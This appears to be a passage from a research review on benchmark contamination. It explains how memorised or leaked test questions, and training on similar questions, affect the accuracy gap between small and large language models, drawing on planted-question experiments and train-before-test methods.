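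Newer models predict text much better than GPT-2, which makes this kind of control more important. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) examines a procedure in which capable models reproduced training text at essentially the same rate as comparable text from outside the training data, because they were copying words already in the prompt. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), around 40% of the apparently memorised sequences in one dataset were just common text, and the share that was truly memorised generally fell as models grew. The number of truly memorised sequences can still rise with model size, but raw counts of apparently memorised sequences probably exaggerate how fast it rises.

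Larger models also memorise more among newer models. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families with public training data. Within each family, recall grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of size. In the OLMo2 family, the number of memorised sequences rose from 39,219 at 1 billion parameters to 60,509 at 7 billion and 96,284 at 32 billion. A model 32 times as large therefore reproduced about two and a half times as many sequences.

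Memorisation rates differed far more between families, by up to a factor of 100. Carlini and colleagues had similarly found that an OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of GPT-Neo's training data than the smallest GPT-Neo did, even though the two families' training data overlapped. The rule that larger models recall more applies to models trained on similar data, so when a small and a large model come from different developers, their sizes are weak evidence of which one remembers more of a given benchmark.

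Larger models recall more partly because they need fewer repetitions. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that the larger ones memorised 90% of a training set after fewer passes through it, and forgot less as training continued. Familiar books show the effect of repetition too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that larger Llama 2 models reproduced more of *The Great Gatsby*, which all sizes had memorised to some extent. All sizes memorised little of *Orlando*, though the largest, with 70 billion parameters, recalled more of it than the others.

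Recall is linked to size closely enough that a model's size can be estimated from how much it remembers. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, asked models for the next word after short fragments of 37 popular texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, and combined the results into an index. Across 19 models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the index accounted for 95% of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale). When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

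All 19 of those models use every parameter for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound, which is often loose. For one model with a trillion parameters, that bound was 111 billion.

Li did much the same with 1,400 factual questions, many about obscure people and institutions. Accuracy on these accounted for 91% of the variation in size among 93 models. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted factual recall better than the number of active parameters, which supports using the total in arguments about memorisation.

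Both methods depend on larger models recalling more of the texts that every developer's data contains. If a benchmark leaked equally to a small and a large model, the large model should likewise recall more of it. It would then normally score higher if the scores came mostly from recall. The exception is text repeated so often that even the small model has learned all of it.

### Whether two sizes remember the same items

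Two models could recall the same number of benchmark answers but not the same ones. The Pythia models are well suited to testing this because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compared the passages for which each size could reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly.

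| Smaller model | Share of its memorised passages that the 12-billion model also memorised | Share of the 12-billion model's memorised passages that it also memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

The largest model memorised almost everything the small models did, and much more. For every 1,000 passages that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised, the 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised about 598. They had 554 passages in common, which leaves 446 that only the larger model memorised and 44 that only the smaller one did.

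The passages that models of every size memorise tend to be the most repeated ones. Carlini and colleagues found that the text memorised by every size of GPT-Neo was mostly code and heavily duplicated material such as software licences. On passages that only the largest model had memorised, the smaller ones usually produced text on the right theme but with the wrong words. Nikolić found that the ranking of popular texts by how easy they are to complete is also similar across models of all sizes, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

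Two models can therefore have "shared recall" of some answers even if one remembers more than the other. How much a leak narrows the gap between their scores depends on how many answers each remembers. The two hypothetical models would score 80% and 60% on unseen questions, and if both recalled half the benchmark, the gap would halve to 10 points. But if the large model recalls half and the small one recalls only 60% as many answers, as in the Pythia comparison, they score 90% and 72%. The gap is then 18 points, close to the 20 points it would be without the leak.

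The leak would widen the gap between the models on a harder benchmark. Suppose the large model would score 20% on unseen questions and the small model 10%. With the same unequal rates of recall, they score 60% and about 37%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 23. The large model gains more because it has memorised more answers, few of which it could have worked out.

These examples treat benchmark answers like passages of ordinary text, which may not be quite right. Reproducing 32 tokens exactly is much harder than remembering that the answer is C, so a small model might remember the answer long before it could reproduce the passage. The overlap was also measured between models with identical training data. Models from two developers could have been trained on different parts of a benchmark, or one of them might not have been trained on it at all.

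Judging by the Pythia figures, if a small model can recite a benchmark question, a larger model from the same family probably can too. If the small model cannot, the larger one may still have memorised the question, so Biderman and colleagues advise against using a small model to predict what a larger one will not memorise.

### Reasoning beneath memorised answers

A model that has memorised an answer may still be able to work it out. Du, Mondorf and colleagues studied this in *Reason to Rote* (2025) by training small models on tasks with some deliberately wrong answers. For one task, adding two four-digit numbers, they replaced 5% of the sums in the training data with random numbers that differed from the true sum in every digit, so a model could produce them only by memorising them.

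By the end of training, the model gave the wrong answers it had been trained on for the mislabelled problems, but still added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly. Earlier in training, it had given the correct sums even for the mislabelled problems, whose correct answers it had never seen, so it learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers.

The model still used its ability to add on the memorised problems. A model processes its input through a series of layers, and the researchers translated the state after each layer into the first digit of an answer. Partway through the layers, that digit matched the true sum on about 50% of the mislabelled problems and the memorised answer on only about 10%. By the final layer, it no longer matched the true sum and matched the memorised answer almost every time.

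Results from a second task show that the memorised answers partly depended on reasoning. The questions included "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which a model can answer by first identifying the mentor. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model became noticeably worse at producing the wrong answers it had memorised, even though recalling them does not require identifying the mentor. Its performance fell more on new questions.

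These were tiny models on artificial tasks, and the 95% of examples that were correct gave them ample opportunity to learn the skill. A model too weak to solve competition mathematics lacks such reasoning and may have only the stored text. But a model can have both the skill and a memorised answer. It may repeat an error from a benchmark's answer key and still solve the same problem correctly when the numbers change.

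## What leaked test questions do to the gap between sizes

Researchers can measure how a leak affects small and large models by causing one on purpose. They train models from scratch, plant some benchmark questions in the training data a known number of times (the dose), and keep others out (the holdout questions). Accuracy on the holdout questions shows how a model does without a leak, so any extra accuracy on the planted questions comes from having seen them.

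Repeating this with models of several sizes shows how a leak changes the size gap, which is the large model's accuracy minus the small model's. In most of these experiments a light or moderate leak widened the gap, and only a heavy one closed it.

### Four sizes and four doses

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained four models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and split them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and scattered the others through it at random, repeating each question 4, 12, 32 or 144 times depending on its group. (The paper's description of its method gives 36 instead of 32.) They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter,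 the ratio that a study of the Chinchilla model recommended for making the best use of computing power. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones.

The design would fail if seeing one question helped a model answer another. All seven benchmarks contained near-duplicates, such as two questions about how to close a cabinet, so the researchers removed thousands of questions. They then compared a model that scored over 97% on its planted questions with a model that had seen none. On 10,000 holdout questions, the first model scored 42.2% and the second 41.9%, so seeing the planted questions had barely helped the first model answer others.

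The main results, in percent, were:

| Model | Holdout questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 80.70 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 89.20 | 95.50 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 92.95 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 91.85 | 95.40 |
| **Size gap, largest minus smallest** | **9.8** | **19.5** | **25.4** | **11.2** | **−1.1** |

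Without a leak, the largest model led the smallest by 9.8 points. Four copies of each question doubled that lead, and twelve raised it to 25.4 points. At 32 copies the lead had fallen nearly to its original size, and at 144 the smallest model was ahead by 1.1 points, though that difference could be due to chance. With about 2,000 questions in that group, the 95% interval for the largest model's lead is roughly −2.3 to 0.2 points.

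The gap did not widen for every pair of sizes. The 1.6-billion-parameter model led the 774-million-parameter one by 2.9 points on holdout questions, by the same amount on questions with 4 leaked copies, and by 1.0 point on those with 12. When one model is only twice the size of the other, even a moderate leak may leave the gap unchanged or shrink it slightly.

### Why the gap widens and then closes

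The large model learns the planted questions from fewer copies, so the gap between the models widens at first. With more copies, the gap narrows because the small model also learns most of the questions, while the large model has little left to gain.

The earlier formula for scores after a leak applies here too. For a model that recalls a share *r* of the questions and would score *U* without a leak:

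score = *U* + *r* × (1 − *U*)

The holdout accuracy is *U*, so the results above are enough to work out *r* for each model:

| Copies | *r* for the 124-million model | *r* for the 1.6-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 32% |
| 12 | 25% | 63% |
| 32 | 67% | 83% |
| 144 | 94% | 90% |

If *L* and *S* are the accuracies of the large and small models without a leak, the leak changes the gap by:

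*r*(large) × (1 − *L*) − *r*(small) × (1 − *S*)

The small model can gain more from the leak because it misses more questions (57.8% in this experiment, against 47.9% for the large model). The leak therefore widens the gap only if the large model's *r* is more than 1.2 times the small model's. The ratio was 3.2 at 4 copies, 2.5 at 12 and 1.25 at 32. At 144 copies, the small model's *r* was slightly higher than the large model's.

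On an easier benchmark, where the large model already does well, it needs a bigger advantage in recall to extend its lead, so a leak is more likely to narrow the gap. For the earlier pair of hypothetical models, which would score 80% and 60% without a leak, the large model's *r* would have to be more than double the small model's for the gap to widen.

When every question leaks heavily to both a small and a large model, they score about the same, close to 100%. At 144 copies, all four models scored between 95.4% and 96.5%, although none got much more than half of the holdout questions right.

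### When the model has to write out a solution

Schaeffer and colleagues used a harder test of memory than multiple choice. They planted between 1 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including solutions, in the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, then asked the models to write out solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies. This gives a cleaner comparison than planting different numbers of copies in one training run, but it limited them to smaller models.

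Up to 10 copies of the leaked questions made little difference to scores at any model size, but with around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models scored higher overall and gained more at every number of copies.

Memorising a written solution takes more copies because the model has to get a long series of tokens right. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and one wrong token makes it incorrect. A model that recalls each token with 99% probability will complete the solution 13% of the time, and one with 99.9% probability will complete it 82% of the time. A small improvement in recall can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Small and large models can have similar accuracy when both complete nearly all the solutions or almost none, but similar accuracy near zero is not evidence of recall.

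The models had learned nothing they could use on a different version of the problems. Rewording the problems while keeping the numbers, or changing the numbers while keeping the wording, reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.04%, regardless of the model's size or how many copies it had seen.

The test set made up a far larger share of the training data here than it would in a commercial model. At 100 copies, it was about a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest's. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta used for Llama 3, the same 100 copies would make up about 0.001%.

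### Dilution

The number of copies of a test question in the training data is an incomplete measure of a leak, because a larger model gains more accuracy from the same number of copies. Bordt and colleagues trained their largest model on about 13 times as much text as their smallest, so each copy was a much smaller share of its training data, yet it still gained more than the smallest from 4 or 12 copies. When they trained every size on the same 7 billion tokens, the difference in gains was larger. Four copies raised the accuracy of the 124-million-parameter model by 5 points and that of the 1.6-billion-parameter model by 20.

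At a fixed model size, training on more text reduced the effect of leaked questions. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of the test questions raised the score by 18 points when it was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, but made no detectable difference at 300 tokens per parameter.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, came closer to the way developers train a family of models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text with the same planted material, once with 100 billion tokens and once with 500 billion. The planted texts included benchmark questions, book passages and biographies, each appearing between 1 and 256 times.

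The larger model memorised more of every type of material, however many copies the training text contained, and its memorisation was measurable with fewer copies. Spreading the same copies through five times as much text weakened memorisation on nearly every task. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

As with MATH, the models learned only narrowly. When the researchers added paraphrases of MMLU questions to the training data of a small and a large model, neither did better than chance on the original questions. Training on questions from WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, did not help when the researchers tested the models on the same questions in a different format.

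*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the planted-question experiment with newer models, which use the OLMo-2 design and have 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 210 billion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. Four copies of a question raised its accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. The 1.6-billion-parameter model in the earlier experiment, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, gained 15.6 and 43.3 points from the same numbers of copies. The two models also differ in design and question formatting, but the extra training text probably accounts for most of the difference in gains.

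Adding 19 points to the newer model's holdout accuracy of about 55% gives about 74%, which is well below the ceiling that every model reached at the same dose in the earlier experiment. The leak still helped larger models more, so it widened the gap between sizes.

*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the same leak can have a large effect in one model and almost none in another. How much of a test set a model memorises depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and on what the paper calls its incentive, the relative reduction in training error it would get by memorising the test set. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error over all the text, so a passage that makes up one token in a thousand can affect that average ten times as much as one that makes up one in ten thousand. The paper therefore measures the dose as the test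 set's share of the training tokens.

If two models are trained on the same text, as in *Hubble*, the test set makes up the same share of the data for both, but the larger model has more capacity to memorise it. In *Hubble*, the larger model did memorise more. If the models are instead trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, the test set makes up a smaller share of the larger model's data, which may offset its extra capacity. This may be why the 774-million and 1.6-billion-parameter models both gained 15.6 points from four copies of the test set.

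### Forgetting and timing

Training on more text weakens the effect of leaked questions, largely because models forget them. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions only early in a long training run, when their 124-million-parameter model had trained on between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. After another 20 tokens per parameter, every number of copies tested still raised the model's accuracy. After 100 more, none did, not even 144 copies.

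The forgetting depended on the later text being new. When the researchers trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead, it forgot some of what it had memorised and then stopped forgetting.

Forgetting may not always be complete. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that 144 early copies still had a statistically significant effect after a similar amount of further training. They also found an effect for 4 copies but not for the numbers of copies in between. They attributed this pattern to differences between the groups of questions.

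One contributor is weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If *γ* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and *λ* is the weight decay, then after *T* steps at a constant learning rate the share of an early adjustment that remains is:

(1 − *γλ*)^*T*

The *Hubble* models were trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of about 0.00022. At these settings, weight decay would shrink an adjustment made at the first step to about 35% of its original size over the 48,000 steps of training on 100 billion tokens, and to about 0.5% over the 238,500 steps of training on 500 billion tokens.

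In tests by Bordt and colleagues, models forgot planted questions faster than this formula predicts, and forgot some even without weight decay. If larger models do the same, the formula gives an upper limit on what they retain. On that assumption, the researchers estimate that OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%.

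The timing of a leak matters for the same reason. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models and put the questions in a different part of each training run. The model given all the copies in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while the one given them in the last quarter had memorised more than a model given them throughout training.

Bordt and colleagues also tested forgetting in OLMo-7B. They took a partly trained version, showed it every question from four benchmarks four times, and then resumed normal training. Its accuracy on those benchmarks rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain was gone. The effect was no longer significant on two benchmarks and had fallen to about 2 points on the other two.

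The same test on a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo suggests that small models forget sooner. The 7-billion model has 5.9 times as many parameters and needed about 5.9 times as much new text to forget the same proportion. Developers often train several sizes on similar amounts of text, which gives the small models far more tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3's 8-billion and 70-billion models on about 15 trillion tokens each, or roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 210 for the larger. The larger model would therefore be more likely to retain test questions leaked halfway through training, which would widen the gap.

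A result from Schaeffer and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They trained models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text and measured how well the models predicted the MATH test set. The extra text improved the predictions of models that had seen few copies of the test set and worsened those of models that had seen many. It began to do harm at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model, but at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter one. The researchers conclude that larger models lose the benefit of a leak more readily. But they increased the text in proportion to model size, so the larger model also read more new text. It may also have memorised more from each copy, and so had more to lose.

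Training after the main stage can also erase the effect of a leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's separate set of practice problems, models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set got better at predicting it, while those that had seen more than 10 got worse. The extra training usually helped on new versions of the test problems, even for models that had seen many copies, so those models were learning something general about the problems while forgetting memorised solutions.

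### Leaks that nobody planted

The evidence from ordinary training data is less consistent. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* examined four Llama 1 models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters and three Pythia models with 1.4 billion to 12 billion. The researchers searched the training data for passages that overlapped with 13 benchmarks. They estimated how much the leak helped a model by subtracting its score on the questions without a substantial overlap from its score on the whole benchmark.

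Larger models benefited more from leaked test questions in about half of the pairings of model and benchmark. For Llama 1, these included GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and HumanEval. On TriviaQA and three common-sense tests, the smaller Llama 1 models benefited more. In other cases, size made almost no difference.

The researchers suggest that on the benchmarks where small models benefited more, the large ones had little to gain because they would have done well without the leak. Llama 1's four highest scores were on those benchmarks. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a leak can narrow the gap on an easy benchmark even if the large model recalls more. Among the Pythia models, which were weaker overall, the larger ones instead benefited more on TriviaQA.

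These estimates are less reliable than those from planted questions. The questions with overlapping passages may be easier anyway, and a passage that shares a few words with a question may not contain the answer. But the study covers naturally occurring leaks and models up to 65 billion parameters, far larger than any in the planted experiments.

The study also found signs that a single matching passage could help, whereas in Bordt and colleagues' preliminary tests one copy often added only 1 or 2 points. A question with one match may also have reworded copies elsewhere in the training data, which a search for identical strings would miss.

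### Which leaks could produce equal scores

Very light leaks, and early leaks whose effect later training has erased, leave the accuracy gap between small and large models roughly unchanged. If two models tie after such a leak, they would probably have tied without it. A moderate leak to both models usually makes a tie less likely, unless they are close in size or the large one was already near the maximum score.

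Small and large models can reach similar accuracy if the test questions leak heavily into the training data of both. The number of copies needed depends on the benchmark and the rest of the training. It was between 32 and 144 for multiple-choice questions with 20 training tokens per parameter, and about 100 for written solutions. Models trained on more text per parameter would need more copies, or copies that appear too late in training to be forgotten.

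The gap narrows less when only some of the questions leak heavily. If half of the questions in Bordt and colleagues' experiment had leaked 144 times and the other half not at all, the smallest and largest models would have scored about 69% and 74%. The gap would have been 4.4 points, compared with 9.8 with no leak. Narrowing it to 2 points would have required about 72% of the questions to leak 144 times.

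A small model can match a large one more easily if it has seen the leaked questions more often. In the same experiment, the smallest model scored 80.7% on questions it had seen 32 times, and the largest scored 82.3% on questions it had seen 12 times. On questions the largest model had never seen, it scored 52.1%, while the smallest scored 56.9% after seeing them 12 times. Unequal exposure is plausible when the models come from different developers, or when one developer gives a small model extra training at the end. Yang and colleagues used such a late stage to train their 13-billion-parameter model, which matched GPT-4, on paraphrased test questions.

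VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 both scored well below the maximum score on IMO-AnswerBench. If the whole benchmark had leaked heavily to both models, their scores would probably have been much higher. A partial leak, or a heavier leak to the smaller model, could still explain these scores. On the mathematics examination, both models scored about 94, which is high enough to be consistent with a heavy leak to both.

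### How far the small experiments apply

The numbers of copies in these experiments are not reliable thresholds for commercial models. The largest models that researchers trained from scratch with planted questions had 8 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 3 billion. Leading models are far larger and go through long stages of further training that the experiments left out. Researchers also usually did only one training run for each combination of model size and number of copies.

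The experimental models also had little ability of their own. Those in the MATH study could solve almost none of the problems without a leak, so their scores measured only recall. A leading model can solve many of the problems without a leak, so it has less to gain from one. The extra gain that put large models ahead at moderate doses may therefore shrink or disappear.

Real leaks include discussions, translations and reworded versions of test questions as well as exact copies. Bordt and colleagues planted only exact copies, partly because they expected models this small to make less use of related text. More capable models can learn from related text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* trained the newer Olmo 3 on reworded benchmark questions, and a summary of the work, *soft contamination*, reports that accuracy rose by up to 22 points. The small models in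 the MATH study and in *Hubble* could not transfer memorised answers from one wording of a question to another. Experiments with small models may therefore underestimate how much a leak helps larger ones.

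## Training on questions like those in the benchmark

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without using any of the test questions, by training it on similar ones. On MMLU, for instance, a model does better after training on questions with four lettered options, whatever their subject. It does better still if the practice questions cover the same subjects at the same level, and some of them may be reworded test questions.

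Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call training on questions like those in a benchmark "training on the test task", and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. Some developers mix question-and-answer data into a model's initial training text. Others, including the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, choose training text partly by checking how different mixtures affect benchmark scores. If a small model has had much more of such training than a large one, the two may get the same score even though the large model would do better if both had equal amounts of it.

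### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of this training in 56 base models, which have had only their initial training on text and ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 because developers began to describe training on such questions in their technical reports in late 2023.

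They made the comparison at equal compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

Here *C* is compute and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. The threshold *c* is the logarithm of the compute below which models do no better than guessing, and *α* is how fast accuracy rises with compute beyond that threshold. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead in accuracy over older models with the same compute. *ε* is random error.

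The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 examples from two mathematics datasets for GSM8K. After three passes through this material, the older models had made most of the gains. The two groups were now within about half a point of each other on both benchmarks, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

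In a second experiment, the researchers checked that training on similar questions could produce such a lead by itself. They copied the larger older models and trained the copies on the same material for one pass. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both groups then received the full training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

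These comparisons hold compute constant, not size, but they show how training on similar questions could make a small model as accurate as a larger one. Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy on MMLU rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A lead of 7.3 points would then equal the gain from 2.3 times as much compute. If two models trained on the same amount of text, but only the smaller one trained on similar questions, it could match a model with 2.3 times as many parameters.

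More training text can make up for a large difference in size. In one comparison, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times as large. Meta trained the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations respectively. The two models had therefore used nearly the same compute, which makes their similar results less surprising than the parameter counts alone would suggest.

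A lack of practice can also leave small and large models with similar scores, both close to guessing. Before the extra training, the older models needed about as much compute as Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model to beat guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed only about as much as the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Without this practice, models of these two sizes would both score about 25%, and the gap between them would appear only after training.

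### Why the lead does not look like memorisation

The newer models might have been ahead because their training data contained more leaked questions. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC, which has school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Researchers usually score both without listing the options for the model. They measure the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer after the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. On MMLU, the model is given all four options and has to pick a letter.

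With the usual scoring, newer and older models did about equally well on ARC and HellaSwag. The researchers then presented the same questions in MMLU's format:

| Benchmark | Difference with usual scoring | Newer models' lead with lettered options | Difference with lettered options after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

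The questions and answers were the same throughout, so if the newer models had simply memorised more of them, they should have had an advantage with the usual scoring too. Their lead appeared only when they had to choose a letter, which suggests that they were better at multiple choice. Smaller models are particularly prone to choosing option A, so practice with the format may be especially useful to them.

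The researchers made the reverse change to MMLU, hiding the options and scoring the text of the answers, and the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to an insignificant 0.8. This result is weaker evidence by itself, because a model that had memorised MMLU's answers as letters might also lose its advantage when the letters were removed, as the *Hubble* models did when the format of WinoGrande changed.

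Memorisation does not explain the effect of equal training as easily. Practice on other questions could not have taught the older models the answers to leaked ones, so newer models that had memorised many answers should have stayed ahead. They could have lost their lead if the extra training made them forget those answers, as it did for some models in the experiments with planted copies of MATH. But forgetting should have lowered the newer models' scores, which generally rose a little. A few did get worse at first, and the researchers retrained those with smaller adjustments.

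Equal training did not remove the lead on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest MATH problems it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Some of the lead may have remained because MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the extra training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The remaining lead could come from real progress or from a kind of practice that the extra training did not supply.

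### Training both models before testing them

The same method can test a tie between a small and a large model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call it train-before-test, and the steps are:

1. Measure both models' accuracy as they are, with the same prompts and scoring rules.
2. Find training questions for the same task, and remove any that also appear in the test. Set some aside as a validation set.
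3. Train both models on the remaining questions. Try several learning rates for each model, because a rate that suits one may harm the other.
4. Keep the version of each model that does best on the validation set. If accuracy is still rising at the end of training, add more questions or more passes, since the models are equally prepared only when neither has more to gain.
5. Test both models again and calculate the gap with its interval.

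Zhang and colleagues trained for five passes at each of three learning rates, with up to 50,000 questions per benchmark.

The change in each model's score is as informative as the final gap:

| Result of the training | What it suggests about the original tie |
|---|---|
| The large model improves more and moves ahead | The large model had lacked practice |
| Both improve by a similar amount and stay tied | Both had lacked practice, so unequal practice did not cause the tie |
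| Neither improves and they stay tied | Both were already well prepared, or both are near the ceiling |
| The small model improves more and moves ahead | The small model had lacked practice, and the tie understated its ability |
| The small model gets worse | It may have forgotten memorised answers, or the training settings may have damaged it |

If the large model moves ahead after the training, the small model may have owed its original score to practice or to leaked questions. The size of the new gap helps to distinguish practice from leaks. Suppose the large model usually leads by 15 points on comparable tests. If it leads by 15 after the training, unequal practice is enough to explain the original tie. If it leads by only 5, something else is still raising the small model's score, possibly a leak. If the models stay tied, they may be equally good at the task, or both may have memorised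 the test. Training both on other questions cannot rule out memorisation.

The case for trusting the scores after training is that they agree better across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after training, and compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average *τ* rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before training and 88% after it. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) reported that rankings of models from the same family went from strong disagreement to near-perfect agreement. If a small model ties with a larger one from its own family on a single benchmark, the tie may well disappear once both have had the same training.

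Agreement between rankings doesn't prove that they are correct. But the scores after training on questions like those in the benchmark also tracked the amount of compute used to train each model. The base models' ability to predict ordinary text was also a good guide to their ranking after this training. Both results suggest that training on such questions revealed differences that already existed between the models.

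Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which is what a user gets immediately, from its potential, which is what it can do after preparation. A small model that matches a large one only without preparation is still as useful for that task when neither is prepared. The method cannot always be used, because many benchmarks have no training questions and some companies do not allow outsiders to train their models freely. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and applying the method to DeepSeek V3.2 would mean training a model almost 50 times as large.

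### Practice without a training set

The result can also depend on which training questions the researcher chooses. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, which is enough to create or hide a gap between two models.

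Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, the model practises on the single example and learns what kind of response the test requires. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times, and training rewards responses that agree with the most common answer. This stage does not use the correct answers. On MATH500, the choice of example changed the final score by less than a point.

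Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to several versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model had received the same additional training, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model scored higher than some of the others. The versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's solutions, still scored higher than the base model.

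A model's benchmark score can be misleading if the model hasn't trained on similar questions, as results for a smaller Llama model show. The base version, with 3 billion parameters, had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, compared with 50.0% for a version with reasoning training. After both were trained on one labelled example and a set of unlabelled questions, the base version scored 40.5% and the other scored 46.3%. This additional training could hardly have taught the base model most of the mathematics in the test, so it must have been able to do much of it already.

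All these comparisons were between models of the same size, so they do not measure the gap between sizes, but they show that familiarity with a task can raise scores by more than many of the gaps between small and large models. VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 were both trained for reasoning, but it is hard to tell from their scores whether one had more practice on competition problems.

The 27-point figure probably overstates the effect of familiarity alone. The scores before practice came from other papers, which may have used different prompts and limits, while Wang and Heckel ran all the tests after practice themselves. They also stopped answers at 3,072 tokens, which could have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

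To check whether training on test questions defeats the purpose of the test, the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The models scored almost the same on each half, so they had not merely adapted to the particular questions they were trained on.

Rewarding the most common answer works only if the model is already right often enough. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a set of medical cases, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses. A small model is more likely to fail in this way than a large one, and the failure would look like a real gap in ability. The method is also unsuitable for programming, where two correct solutions can look quite different.

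### Questions with the same meaning

Some training data is so similar to the test that it is hard to say whether the test has leaked. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, however different the wording. In one of its examples, an exercise from the programming benchmark MBPP is to turn a list that contains other lists into a single flat list, and the training data contained a different program that does this.

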